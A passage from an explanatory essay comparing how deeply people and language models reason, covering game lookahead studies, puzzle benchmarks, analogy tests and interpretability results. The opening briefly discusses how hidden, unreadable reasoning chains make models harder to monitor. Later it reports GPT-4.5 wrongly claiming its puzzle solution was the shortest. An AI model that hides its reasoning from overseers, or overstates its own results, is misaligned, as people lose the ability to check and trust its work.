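| Network that also passes a hidden state from each token to the next | 10,060 |
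| Transformer that feeds its final vector back in instead of a word | 600,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to be wary of recurrent designs, because people can monitor a model's reasoning more easily when the model has to write it down. The length of the hidden chain can depend heavily on whether people can read the intermediate results. DiffusionGemma drafts a passage and then revises all of it together, up to 48 times. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's hidden chain at up to 28.6 times as long as the matching ordinary model's if the drafts are unreadable, but only 1.1 times as long if people can read them.

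*Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists more than a dozen variations on looping that researchers are trying, including ways to add loops to a model that has already been trained. Lunt didn't expect recurrence to be enough by itself. He thought passing vectors instead of words between tokens would only reduce the mismatch between the model's internal states and language. So far, looping has helped models do mathematics, use information from the prompt and combine known facts, nearly all of which Lunt would call shallow thinking.

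## Do people look further ahead than language models?

A thinker can use a long chain of dependent steps to look ahead. Lookahead is easier to measure than insight because people and models can play the same game. So far, practised players seem to look further ahead than the language models of 2025 did. But people new to a game look barely one move ahead, and looking further is only part of playing well.

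### Practised players

The best evidence about how far ahead people look comes from a game played on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Two players take turns putting a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 10¹⁶ possible positions, too many for anyone to work through them all.

Nobody can see how far ahead a person is thinking either, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, inferred it from the moves people chose. They wrote a program, meant to play as people do, that scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row, and then explores the most promising continuations. It drops moves that look bad and sometimes overlooks a pattern, as an inattentive person would. For each player, they found the settings that best predicted that player's moves. Planning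 depth is the number of moves, counting both players', in the best line of play the program finds with those settings. The program predicted 41% of people's moves exactly, far more than chance. It also predicted roughly how long people took to move and where on the board they looked.

Thirty people then played the game over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in all. A thousand users of a phone app, who had each played at least 100 games, also planned further ahead as they gained experience.

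The thirty players improved more by having fewer lapses of attention than by planning further ahead. They gained 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use for ratings. A player who gains that much should score about 63% against their former self. The researchers attributed 46 of the 90 points to fewer lapses and 36 to deeper planning. In another experiment, people with 20 seconds per move planned further ahead than people with 5 seconds but played no better, perhaps because they also overlooked more.

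Psychologists have long argued about whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place this study within that debate. The two abilities are hard to separate, because the stronger players were also better at reconstructing the game's important patterns from memory. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that better pattern recognition lets players evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead.

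The evidence that planning depth increases with practice is stronger than the evidence for the depth itself, which the researchers estimated at four to six moves. That is more than the players reported and more than earlier studies found. The program often keeps searching after its choice is settled, and the estimates fell when the researchers made it stop sooner. They also think people plan only the first few moves concretely and the later ones loosely.

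### What models write down and what they use

A model's chain of thought partly shows how far ahead it looks. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play the same game in a tournament, with every pair playing four times. They could measure depth for only 14 of the models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show users only summaries of their best models' reasoning. GPT-5 converted each of 9,696 chains of thought into a tree of the moves, replies and counter-replies that the model had considered. A person did the same for 140 of them, and the two agreed on the tree's greatest depth in 98.6% of cases.

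The furthest the models looked ahead was 1.78 moves on average, with individual models averaging between 1.00 and 3.48. Models that considered more candidates for their own next move won more often. Once the researchers took this into account, looking further ahead made no detectable difference to how often a model won, although with so few models they could have missed a small effect. More search did help OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which built larger search trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium.

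Chen and colleagues then asked whether the models used the deeper parts of their trees. Suppose a move makes three in a row but lets the opponent force a win a few moves later. A chess program would reject the move, because it scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming that both players choose their best moves. A short-sighted player would judge only the position right after the move, and might like it.

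The short-sighted rule predicted every model's moves better than the other rule did. On turns where only one of the two rules was right, the short-sighted rule was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the opposite for people.

To test this more directly, the researchers cut paragraphs from three models' reasoning and had each model choose its move again using the text that remained.

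| What the researchers removed | How often the move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2% |
| The final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32–60% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the chosen move | 2.5–4.5% |
| The final decision and only the deeper analysis of the main rejected move | 0–2% |

Lookahead is often most useful for ruling out a tempting move. If the deeper analysis had done that, removing it should have made the model choose the tempting move, but the last row shows that this almost never happened.

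So these models wrote out lookahead that they mostly didn't use. Chen and colleagues mention that leaving it unused may be sensible, since a model's picture of the board could become less reliable with every imagined move. They also say that human expertise rests primarily on deeper search. That claim is stronger than the study of people supports, because better attention contributed more to those players' improvement than deeper search did.

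The figures of 1.78 moves and four to six moves were also measured in different ways. The human figure comes from fitting a program to people's choices, while the figure for models includes only moves they wrote down, and a model can work out some steps without writing them.

Recognising a pattern can also replace looking ahead. A player who sees that the opponent has three in a row with an open end doesn't have to imagine the next move to recognise the danger. Chen and colleagues' short-sighted rule counts such patterns, and the models that gave more weight to their opponents' threats won more games. A "myopic" player who notices threats can therefore avoid many later losses.

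All the models in the depth analysis date from 2025 or earlier. The result is fairly strong evidence about how those models played this one game, but much weaker evidence about models from late 2026.

### First-time players

The people in the 2023 study had played the game many times, so beginners are a fairer comparison for a model that has only read the rules. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people played variants of tic-tac-toe with unfamiliar boards and rules, each variant only once. In one variant, the second player could place two pieces on the first turn.

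A program that looked one move ahead explained people's choices best in 37 of 41 games. It rated each move only by how much it would help the player's goal and hinder the opponent's. It did better than a version of the 2023 program that searched about five moves ahead. Deeper search matched people's choices about as well only late in the game, when fewer moves were left.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, which found that people's planning depth was already about five in the first session. A session included several games, so those players were not complete beginners for long, but the gap also suggests that the measured depth depends a lot on which program the researchers fit. If the newer result is right, beginners choose their moves much as Chen and colleagues' models did.

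GPT-5 did better than people at a related task, judging a new game before playing it. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' estimates of how likely each side was to win at games from the same collection. For the 78 games where the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, GPT-5's estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in results, compared with 62% for people's estimates and 31% for GPT-4's when it answered immediately. A program that searched five moves ahead reached 87%.

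GPT-5 must have predicted something about how play would go, but its reasoning is hidden, so it's unclear whether it simulated whole games. DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible, sometimes did, but it relied more on other approaches, such as comparing the game with familiar ones.

### Lunt's board games

Lunt's experiment in *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* was meant to test deep thinking as Lunt defines it, with looking ahead counted as shallow. The six players were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, a program that moved at random, and a team of five people Lunt knew. Each person played each game at most once, so that nobody could learn from one match to the next.

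Lunt used three classic games (chess, Go on a small board, and Connect 4) and invented a counterpart for each, called Fantastical Chess, Shove, and Hugs and Kisses. Lunt rated the two chess games the most complex, and Connect 4 and its counterpart the simplest. Every player played every other player once at each game, for a total of 90 matches. On each turn, the models received the rules, the earlier positions, and a list of legal moves, and were encouraged to think very deeply.

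Lunt predicted that models would differ less from one another at complex games than at simple ones, because newer models had improved mostly at shallow thinking. Lunt also predicted that models would do worse against people at complex games, which need deep thinking, and that they would do worse at the new games, where they had no memorised strategies.

A win was worth one point and a draw half a point:

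| Game | People | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Fantastical Chess | 4.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Go (9 × 9) | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Shove | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Connect 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Hugs and Kisses | 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 23.5 | 27 | 14 | 12 | 5.5 | 8 |
| Share of 30 possible points | 78% | 90% | 47% | 40% | 18% | 27% |

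Lunt's post gives GPT-5's win rate as 30% and the people's as 26%, because Lunt divided each player's points by all 90 matches. Each player played only 30, so GPT-5 won 90% of the points available to it.

Lunt considered the second prediction clearly supported. At the two chess games, people scored 9.5 out of 10 and GPT-5 scored 8. But the evidence that people were better than GPT-5 at these games comes from the two matches they played against each other. People won the chess match, and the scores for Fantastical Chess are consistent with either a win for the people or a draw.

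At the two simplest games, GPT-5 scored 10 and people scored 5. Most of that gap comes from Hugs and Kisses, where people did worse than the random player. At Connect 4, they lost only to GPT-5. These results make it hard to conclude that people are generally worse at simple games, or that complexity made the difference.

The evidence for the first prediction is weaker still. Lunt found that the models' ratings were somewhat closer together at the complex games than at the simple ones. GPT-5 finished 5.5 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo at the complex games and 7 points ahead at the simple ones. But it finished 9 points ahead at Go and Shove, which Lunt placed in the middle for complexity. If complexity reduced the gap between models, the gap at those games should have been between 5.5 and 7 points.

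A commenter objected that the models were improving at complex games too, contrary to Lunt's hypothesis. Lunt replied that more brute force helps at any game, and that the hypothesis was only that models would improve less at the complex ones. That is consistent with what Lunt predicted beforehand. But the improvement at the chess games was large, from 2.5 out of 10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8 for GPT-5.

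The third prediction failed, as Lunt acknowledged. GPT-5 scored 13 out of 15 at the classic games and 14 at the new ones. Lunt had expected GPT-5 to play chess at a strong intermediate level and concluded that it had memorised too little to have an advantage at the classic games. The people's scores fell from 14 at the classic games to 9.5 at the new ones, again largely because of Hugs and Kisses. This counts against the idea that people, unlike models, can work out a new game while playing it.

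Lunt was also struck by how badly the models played chess. GPT-4.1 lost its queen to an opponent who had only a king left, and even GPT-5 gave away pieces and missed wins that took one move. A player would need to look only a move or two ahead to avoid these mistakes, so by Lunt's definitions they are failures of shallow thinking.

According to Lunt, models win simple games by brute force, "thinking several moves into the future". Chen and colleagues' results make that doubtful, at least for the models they could examine, which seldom looked more than two moves ahead in a game much like Connect 4. (GPT-5 was not one of them.)

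Lunt called the experiment a pilot that can't prove anything definitively. There was only one match per pair at each game, because models cost money and the human players had limited patience, and those players were not a random sample. Lunt also thought the design unfair to people, who would have improved over many games, while the models would not. (A later section takes up learning of that kind.)

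### Games invented by a model

Lunt wanted to generate new games automatically but decided that inventing varied, playable games itself takes deep thinking. A few months earlier, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to generate games for *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*. The model wrote rules and code for 1,000 two-player games, of which 126 passed checks for bugs, endless play and other problems. In one, players take turns claiming squares on a line of 13, never next to a claimed square, until someone has no legal move. Lunt might reasonably say that such games only recombine familiar parts, though many games that people invent do the same.

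The resulting test is called gg-bench. For each game, the researchers trained a program by having it play against itself for a million steps. Before each move, the program played out 100 possible continuations. A language model was given the rules, the current position and the legal moves, and played 30 matches of each game against the program.

| Model | Matches won |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% |
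| GPT-4o | 9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10% |
| o3-mini | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% |
| o1 | 36% |

The first three models answered without a long chain of thought and the last three are reasoning models, so written reasoning seems to help a lot with unfamiliar games. Verma and colleagues thought the models mainly struggled to plan over several turns and to apply the written rules to new situations.

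For each game, the researchers deliberately chose a beatable opponent, a version of the program that another version could defeat in 91% of matches on average. But the better version had also practised. A person who had only read the rules might also lose most matches to such an opponent, so the models' low scores don't establish that people plan better. The scores are also for models from early 2025 or before, several generations behind those of late 2026.

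### Giving up on a good idea

Looking further ahead along one line of play resembles sticking with one approach to a maths problem. Wang, Liu and colleagues reported in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) that reasoning models often fail to stick with one approach, a habit they called "underthinking". The models they studied, chiefly QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, started on a promising approach, wrote something like "alternatively", and moved on before finishing.

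In one example, QwQ-32B-Preview identified within its first 411 tokens that two equations described ellipses, which was enough to lead to the solution. It then went through 24 more ideas over about 7,270 more tokens and ended with a wrong guess. On one set of 30 competition problems, wrong answers were on average more than three times as long as right ones and contained over five times as many changes of approach.

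A hard problem makes a solver both switch ideas more and fail more, so switching may not have caused the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether the abandoned ideas were promising. Two other models, given the correct answer, judged whether each idea could have led to it. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one idea that passed.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the judging method wrongly passed about 18% of bad ideas in a trial. If its mistakes are independent, a response with ten bad ideas has an 87% chance of containing at least one that passes.

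Better evidence comes from discouraging the switches. When the researchers lowered the probability of words that announce a change of approach, QwQ-32B-Preview solved more problems without further training. At least some of the abandoned ideas must therefore have been worth pursuing.

In the four-in-a-row games, by contrast, models that considered more options did better, probably because a player can judge a move fairly well at a glance, whereas an approach to a maths problem may be worth nothing until someone carries it through.

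Sometimes a solver is right to change course. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examines what happens after a model's reasoning goes wrong. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered two to three times as often as ordinary ones. They still recovered only 23% of the time on one set of visual puzzles. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reasoning, the ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall. Training models to reason at length has evidently made them better at recovering from mistakes on some tasks, but not all.

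### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Apple researchers, makes the best-known argument that reasoning models think less deeply than they appear to. The researchers used puzzles whose size they could increase a little at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

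"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or similar models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles while writing less. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed completely on large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. They failed at about the same size even when they were given the solution method.

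Critics replied that the test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out a long answer. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the models ran into limits on answer length and that some of the puzzles had no solution. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each move takes about eight tokens, while the models could write at most 64,000. They added that even a tiny error rate makes a long answer unlikely to be fully correct. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, the chance of getting all *m* moves right is *p*ᵐ.

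| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the moves | Chance of no errors at 99.9% per move | Chance at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | about 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 8,200 | 36% | 90% |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 65,500 | 0.03% | 44% |

The limit on length explains why models fail at 13 disks, where the moves alone wouldn't fit, but not why they fail at ten, where the moves take up about an eighth of the space. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that accuracy with ten disks collapses as the number of requested moves grows, even when the disks have scrambled labels so that models can't recite a memorised solution. The way accuracy falls fits a build-up of small random errors better than a sudden breakdown of reasoning.

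Either way, the puzzle tests lookahead very little, because a solver who knows the method doesn't need any. Every other move shifts the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and each move in between is the only legal one that leaves the smallest disk alone. The difficulty is in making a thousand of these moves in a row without a mistake. Most people would probably make one too, though a careful person might notice an illegal position and go back.

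Later work uses the puzzle more openly to test how well models carry out instructions. *LEAD* (2026) supplies the best strategy in the prompt and separates two kinds of error, choosing the wrong move and misrecording its result. One of the methods it compares shows the model only the current position and asks for a single move, so the model doesn't have to work from a long record of earlier moves. Other researchers still use such puzzles to look for limits on reasoning, as in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026).

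Khan and colleagues also let models write and run code, which the Apple researchers had not allowed. Their example was another of the Apple puzzles, in which pairs of characters have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. Without code, OpenAI's o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes wrongly declared the puzzle impossible. With code, it solved a version with 20 pairs and a slightly larger boat. Its first plan was wrong, but it discovered this by simulating the crossing and then found a plan that worked. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, could also run code and also started with a bad plan, but it never noticed the mistake.

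This demonstration used two models and did not measure how often they succeed. It does show a model testing a plan, finding that it fails and replacing it, which is closer to what Lunt means by deep thinking than anything the Tower of Hanoi requires. However, the successful method, which moves the characters in couples, may have been in o4-mini's training data.

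## Do people grasp structure where language models match surface patterns?

People also use "deep thinking" to mean recognizing what kind of problem one is facing. For example, someone who notices that every other move in the Tower of Hanoi shifts the smallest disk no longer has to look ahead. Critics say that language models go by a problem's wording and appearance instead. Models do this fairly often, especially when they have to answer at once, but they also represent some ideas in a general form, and people rely on surface features more than the critics assume.

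### Sorting physics problems

The classic experiment on this kind of depth is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), by Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser. They gave 24 textbook problems to eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just finished a course in mechanics. Everyone sorted the problems by how they would solve them, without solving any. The undergraduates mostly grouped problems that mentioned the same objects, such as springs or slopes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the physical law involved, so a block on a slope and a weight on a spring could belong together because both can be solved using conservation of energy.

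The doctoral students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30, so faster recognition alone does not explain how they saw the structure.

The undergraduates had passed the course but still sorted physics problems by surface features such as springs and slopes. People learn to recognize underlying structure one field at a time, and a physicist might well sort legal cases by whether they involve a car. Whether people grasp structure better than models therefore depends a lot on their expertise in the field.

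Even people who know the right structure often fail to use it because they don't see that it's relevant. In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. About a tenth of people thought of it unaided. Others had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. Roughly three in ten of them found the solution without prompting, and about three quarters did once the researchers suggested using the story.

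### Half-representations

In Lunt's version of the charge, we hoped for one super-genius and got "10,000 morons stapled together" because of how models store what they learn. A very wide network has room to memorise a great deal, so training puts less pressure on it to learn general principles. Lunt suggested that a model might have "hundreds of half-representations" of the rules of logic. For example, it might have one version of the idea that correlation is not causation for psychology research and another for software tests that compare two designs. The model would then struggle to make new connections between distant subjects, because the links between them are missing.

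Lunt contrasted this with the human brain, which supposedly implements the rules of logic once. A 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox is good evidence against that. They showed 40 people four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides were A, B, 2 and 3. They asked which cards people would turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is A and 2, because only an A paired with another number can break the rule. None of the 40 people got it right.

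Griggs and Cox also used cards representing people in a bar, with a drink on one side and an age on the other. The rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. This time 73% correctly chose the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the two rules have the same logical form. Psychologists disagree about why the bar version is so much easier, but if the brain applied a single set of logical rules everywhere, the two should have been about equally hard.

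### A bag of map pieces

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth in the earlier discussion about deep models) offered an analogy similar to Lunt's. Someone photographs many small parts of a world map, puts the photographs in a bag and forgets the map. Wentworth thought that a smart human mind would reassemble the photographs into a map, while a model would keep them in the bag and could chain three or four together to answer a question. In his view, the model would never look at the whole map and come up with continental drift, or notice that some of the pieces could not fit together.

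Wentworth had seen something like this in mathematical proofs, where a model would define a symbol to mean one thing and later assume it meant something incompatible. A mathematician who starts with an overall picture of why a theorem is true, and then translates it into symbols, is less likely to do this. Wentworth took the inconsistency as strong evidence that the model had no such picture.

He was deliberately arguing as a sceptic, and he conceded that larger models seem to assemble larger consistent pieces. His counterargument was that people notice and repair inconsistencies as they go, without needing a brain three times the size, though he wasn't very confident of this. (Repairing an inconsistency by learning from it is a matter for the next section.)

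Commenters replied that people also hold pieces of knowledge without connecting them. One had heard a video-game player advise building something "as soon as possible" and then put it near the bottom of a full list of priorities. The same commenter had made a subtler mistake in another game, assuming that a unit of food was worth about as much as a unit of industry, and also that a given percentage increase in food was worth about as much as the same percentage increase in industry. At typical levels, a 10% increase meant about 5 units of industry but only 0.5 units of food, so the two assumptions could not both be right. The commenter needed dozens of hours of play to notice this.

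Others pointed out that using a symbol in two senses is among the most common errors in human proofs, including those by professional mathematicians. They also pointed out that millions of people must have looked at accurate maps without thinking of continental drift. One commenter remembered noticing as a child that the continents seemed to fit together, but Wentworth's comparison was with what "a human-like mind" would do, and most people didn't notice the fit.

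Another reply was that models can look shallow because of how we observe them. People restart and rewind conversations with models and ask them the same thing many times. A person who debated one subject a hundred times, forgetting each debate while the opponent remembered them all, would look shallow too. Models also know so much that we expect them to be good at everything else. A person who could solve problems in algebraic geometry but couldn't connect a headset to a phone after a week of trying would seem seriously confused.

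These replies show that Wentworth set the human standard too high, but they don't show that models meet it as often as people do. As a fairer test, a commenter suggested mixing up the sentences of two proofs that use the same variable names and having a model reconstruct both proofs.

### What is inside the network

Researchers can partly check whether a model has one version of an idea or many. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the activity in the middle of the network was the same in all three languages. This shared activity represented smallness, largeness and the idea of an opposite, while other activity tracked which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model produced a synonym in each language.

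Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. This fits Wentworth's concession about size and goes against Lunt's argument, since a bigger network has more room to memorise and so should have less need to share features. The two models may differ in other ways, so size may not be the whole explanation.

The same researchers found that the model uses the same arithmetic feature in different contexts. To add 36 and 59, the model uses a feature that responds to numbers ending in 6 and 9 and indicates that their sum ends in 5. That feature was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as when the model predicted the year of an academic journal from its volume number.

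Other findings fit Lunt's view better. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), which Khalid and colleagues cite, argues that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general method. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but could identify the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. Models have little trouble reversing such a fact when the prompt states it. Greenblatt found a similar gap in Claude Opus 4.5, which could chain facts from the prompt much better than facts it had to recall.

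Wentworth's image therefore fits a model's stored knowledge better than its use of text in its context. People also store some knowledge in only one direction. Most can recite the alphabet easily but struggle to say it backwards.

None of these findings covers Lunt's own example, the difference between correlation and causation. A model may have a single shared representation of a concept as common as "opposite" but not of that difference.

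### Alphabets in the wrong order

A more direct test is to change the surface of a problem while keeping its structure. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 beat the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of letter-string analogy. In a simple one, *a b c d* becomes *a b c e*, and the task is to change *i j k l* in the same way. Most people answer *i j k m*.

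Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with altered alphabets and included the alphabet to use in every prompt. They made 28 alphabets by shuffling between 2 and 20 letters, and made others from symbols. If *b* and *u* swap places, for example, the letter after *t* is *b*, so extending *q r s t* by one letter gives *q r s t b*. A solver who relies on the familiar alphabet would write *u* instead.

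GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became much less accurate on simple problems when the alphabet changed, while people's accuracy stayed high. The models could generally identify which letter came before or after another in the new alphabet, so they could handle that part of the task. People and models both did badly on more complex problems even with the ordinary alphabet, such as when the problems also reversed the order of the letters or put distracting ones between them.

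Lewis and Mitchell also used number puzzles in which the solver works out the missing entry of a grid. Moving the gap from its usual place at the bottom right hurt the models' performance a lot but didn't affect people's. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to either. If the models had only been matching familiar strings, unfamiliar symbols should have hurt their performance too.

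In analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's. The models also seemed more sensitive than people to paraphrasing.

The comparison gave people a big advantage. Lewis and Mitchell cut off each model's response at the bracket that closed its answer, didn't prompt for written reasoning, and tested no reasoning models. People saw a worked example first and had 20 to 30 minutes for 14 problems. The researchers chose this setup to match the original claim that GPT-3 could solve new problems without preparation. It suits that purpose but provides little evidence about how a model would do if it could write out the new alphabet and count along it.

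Webb and colleagues replied in 2025 that models did better on the shuffled alphabets when they could run code to help with the auxiliary work, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026). This suggests that at least some failures came from losing track of positions rather than missing the analogy.

Results on other analogies depend on the model. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) describes a test involving word meanings in which Claude 3 matched people but GPT-4 and Llama-405B did not. The review warns against generalising from one setup, but the result undercuts any claim that language models in general are worse than people at analogy.

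### Wrong steps and wrong templates

The puzzles about regions in space in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners* revealed two kinds of failure that are easy to confuse. The ordinary models that received extra training did very well on the kinds of answer that a shortcut could reveal and poorly on most others, as we would expect from surface matching. OpenAI's o3-mini wasn't perfect on any kind of answer but got at least some right for almost every kind. Khalid and colleagues concluded that it was applying the table of rules somewhat systematically, with mistakes.

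o3-mini's accuracy fell in much the same way on puzzles about intervals of time, from 78% with one chain of facts to 44% with two and 30% with three. The researchers could not see its full reasoning, but two small open models missed more of the chains as the number of chains grew, and the smaller one also wrote less. On this evidence, the reasoning models used the right rules but searched badly. The paper warns that newer models may quickly make its conclusions obsolete.

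*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a blog post about models from early 2025, gives more everyday examples. One is a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a 3 × 3 grid. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, made an illegal move and then tried to correct it with another illegal one. GPT-4.5 moved pieces until they were in the right places and claimed that its 30-move solution was the shortest possible, but the shortest takes 15 moves.

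When Claude was first asked in general terms how to solve such a puzzle, it named a suitable algorithm. It was then given the actual puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found the 15 moves. Like the people who had read about the fortress, Claude could use the right idea but didn't think of it without a hint.

The post explains such failures with Thane Ruthenis's view that language models fill in ready-made templates where people would build a model of the actual problem. In one story, Claude suggested that two federal agents pose as health inspectors to get into a hospital, as undercover agents do in fiction, although they could have used their own authority. The post's writer admitted to a similar lapse during a power cut, when their first thought was to pass the time with a video game.

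The post is less convincing when it claims that these failures are strong evidence against current designs, but that success on the same tasks would be no evidence in their favour. The writer reasonably expected developers to fix the published examples, but success on new examples of the same kind would have to count as some evidence. A commenter on Lunt's first post reported that none of the little tricks that broke GPT-3 worked on GPT-5. However, *The Riddle Riddle* used altered riddles in 2026 to show that models still rely on templates, at least with extended reasoning switched off.

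### People and models thinking aloud

The main conclusion of the best-known comparison of how people and models reason has changed. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) first reported that people nest goals within goals and monitor their own thinking, while models rely on "shallow forward chaining", or working step by step from the known facts. That version compared only 30 annotated records of reasoning from people and models.

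One of its examples was the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. A person explained this in 166 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 took 7,632. The model at first counted the squares on a diagonal as alternating in colour, and it reached the right conclusion through a muddled argument.

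The person in another example looks less impressive. This participant was asked to design a reform of American healthcare. They searched Google, found a page that listed four types of system, ranked them on a few criteria and added up the ranks. To the participant's surprise, having patients pay doctors directly ranked first.

The November 2026 version has 1,346 records of people thinking aloud and 450 of open models from 2025 working on the same problems. Li and colleagues looked for 28 elements of reasoning and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), adjusted for length:

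| Element of reasoning | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Arranging ideas in a hierarchy | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| Setting and managing goals | 0.79 | 1.21 |
| Working forward from known facts | 1.11 | 1.69 |
| Checking individual steps | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Forming abstractions | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Awareness of one's own knowledge and limits | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Awareness of the situation | 0.62 | 0.51 |

In the larger sample, models scored higher than people on hierarchy and goals, which models had supposedly lacked. This may be partly because people leave out practised steps when they think aloud. Still, little remains of the original contrast between people who nest their goals and models that simply move from one step to the next.

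People and models still differ in how they monitor themselves. People talked slightly more about their goals and their own limits on problems with no fixed procedure, such as dilemmas and design tasks, than on well-defined problems, while models did so less. Models also checked their work much less on problems with no fixed procedure, while people checked about as much on both kinds. The researchers suspect that models learn to check themselves mainly by training on problems whose answers a computer can mark.

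But more self-awareness does not always mean deeper thinking. People showed more of it when they got the answer wrong, partly because they said things like "I am not good at this type of problems." One problem involved feeling hurt by a friend who is slow to answer texts. A person could draw on their own feelings about texting, which a model answering as an outside adviser would have little reason to do. Both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles.

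When models reasoned successfully, they tended to begin by picking out the features that mattered, much as the doctoral students in Chi's physics study did. But models more often started working towards a solution straight away, as in 45% of cases on one type of problem. When Li and colleagues gave models instructions based on successful reasoning, the five strongest improved by 9.7 percentage points on problems without a fixed procedure, so they could evidently reason better than they did by default. The five weakest got worse overall, apparently because following the instructions was itself a burden.

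### What readers miss

People often take in less of a sentence than they think. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Around 80% answered "two", although they knew that Noah had the ark. People make this mistake even when researchers warn them that some questions contain errors. Almost everyone notices if the question names Nixon instead of Moses, so readers do check the name, but only for a rough fit. Language models make a similar mistake when they answer an altered riddle as if it were the familiar one.

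Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues called this kind of reading "good enough". Readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" often say afterwards that the man hunted the deer, which the sentence doesn't state. In another of Ferreira's experiments, people who heard "The dog was bitten by the man" misidentified who did what about a quarter of the time. They seem to have relied on what usually happens between dogs and men rather than on the grammar.

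People misjudge their understanding of mechanisms too. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked graduate students to rate how well they understood zips, flush toilets, locks and other devices, and then to write out how some of them worked. The students lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people can easily tell when they can't name a capital, but may mistake a vague picture of a toilet for an explanation until they have to write one.

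### Switching into a higher gear

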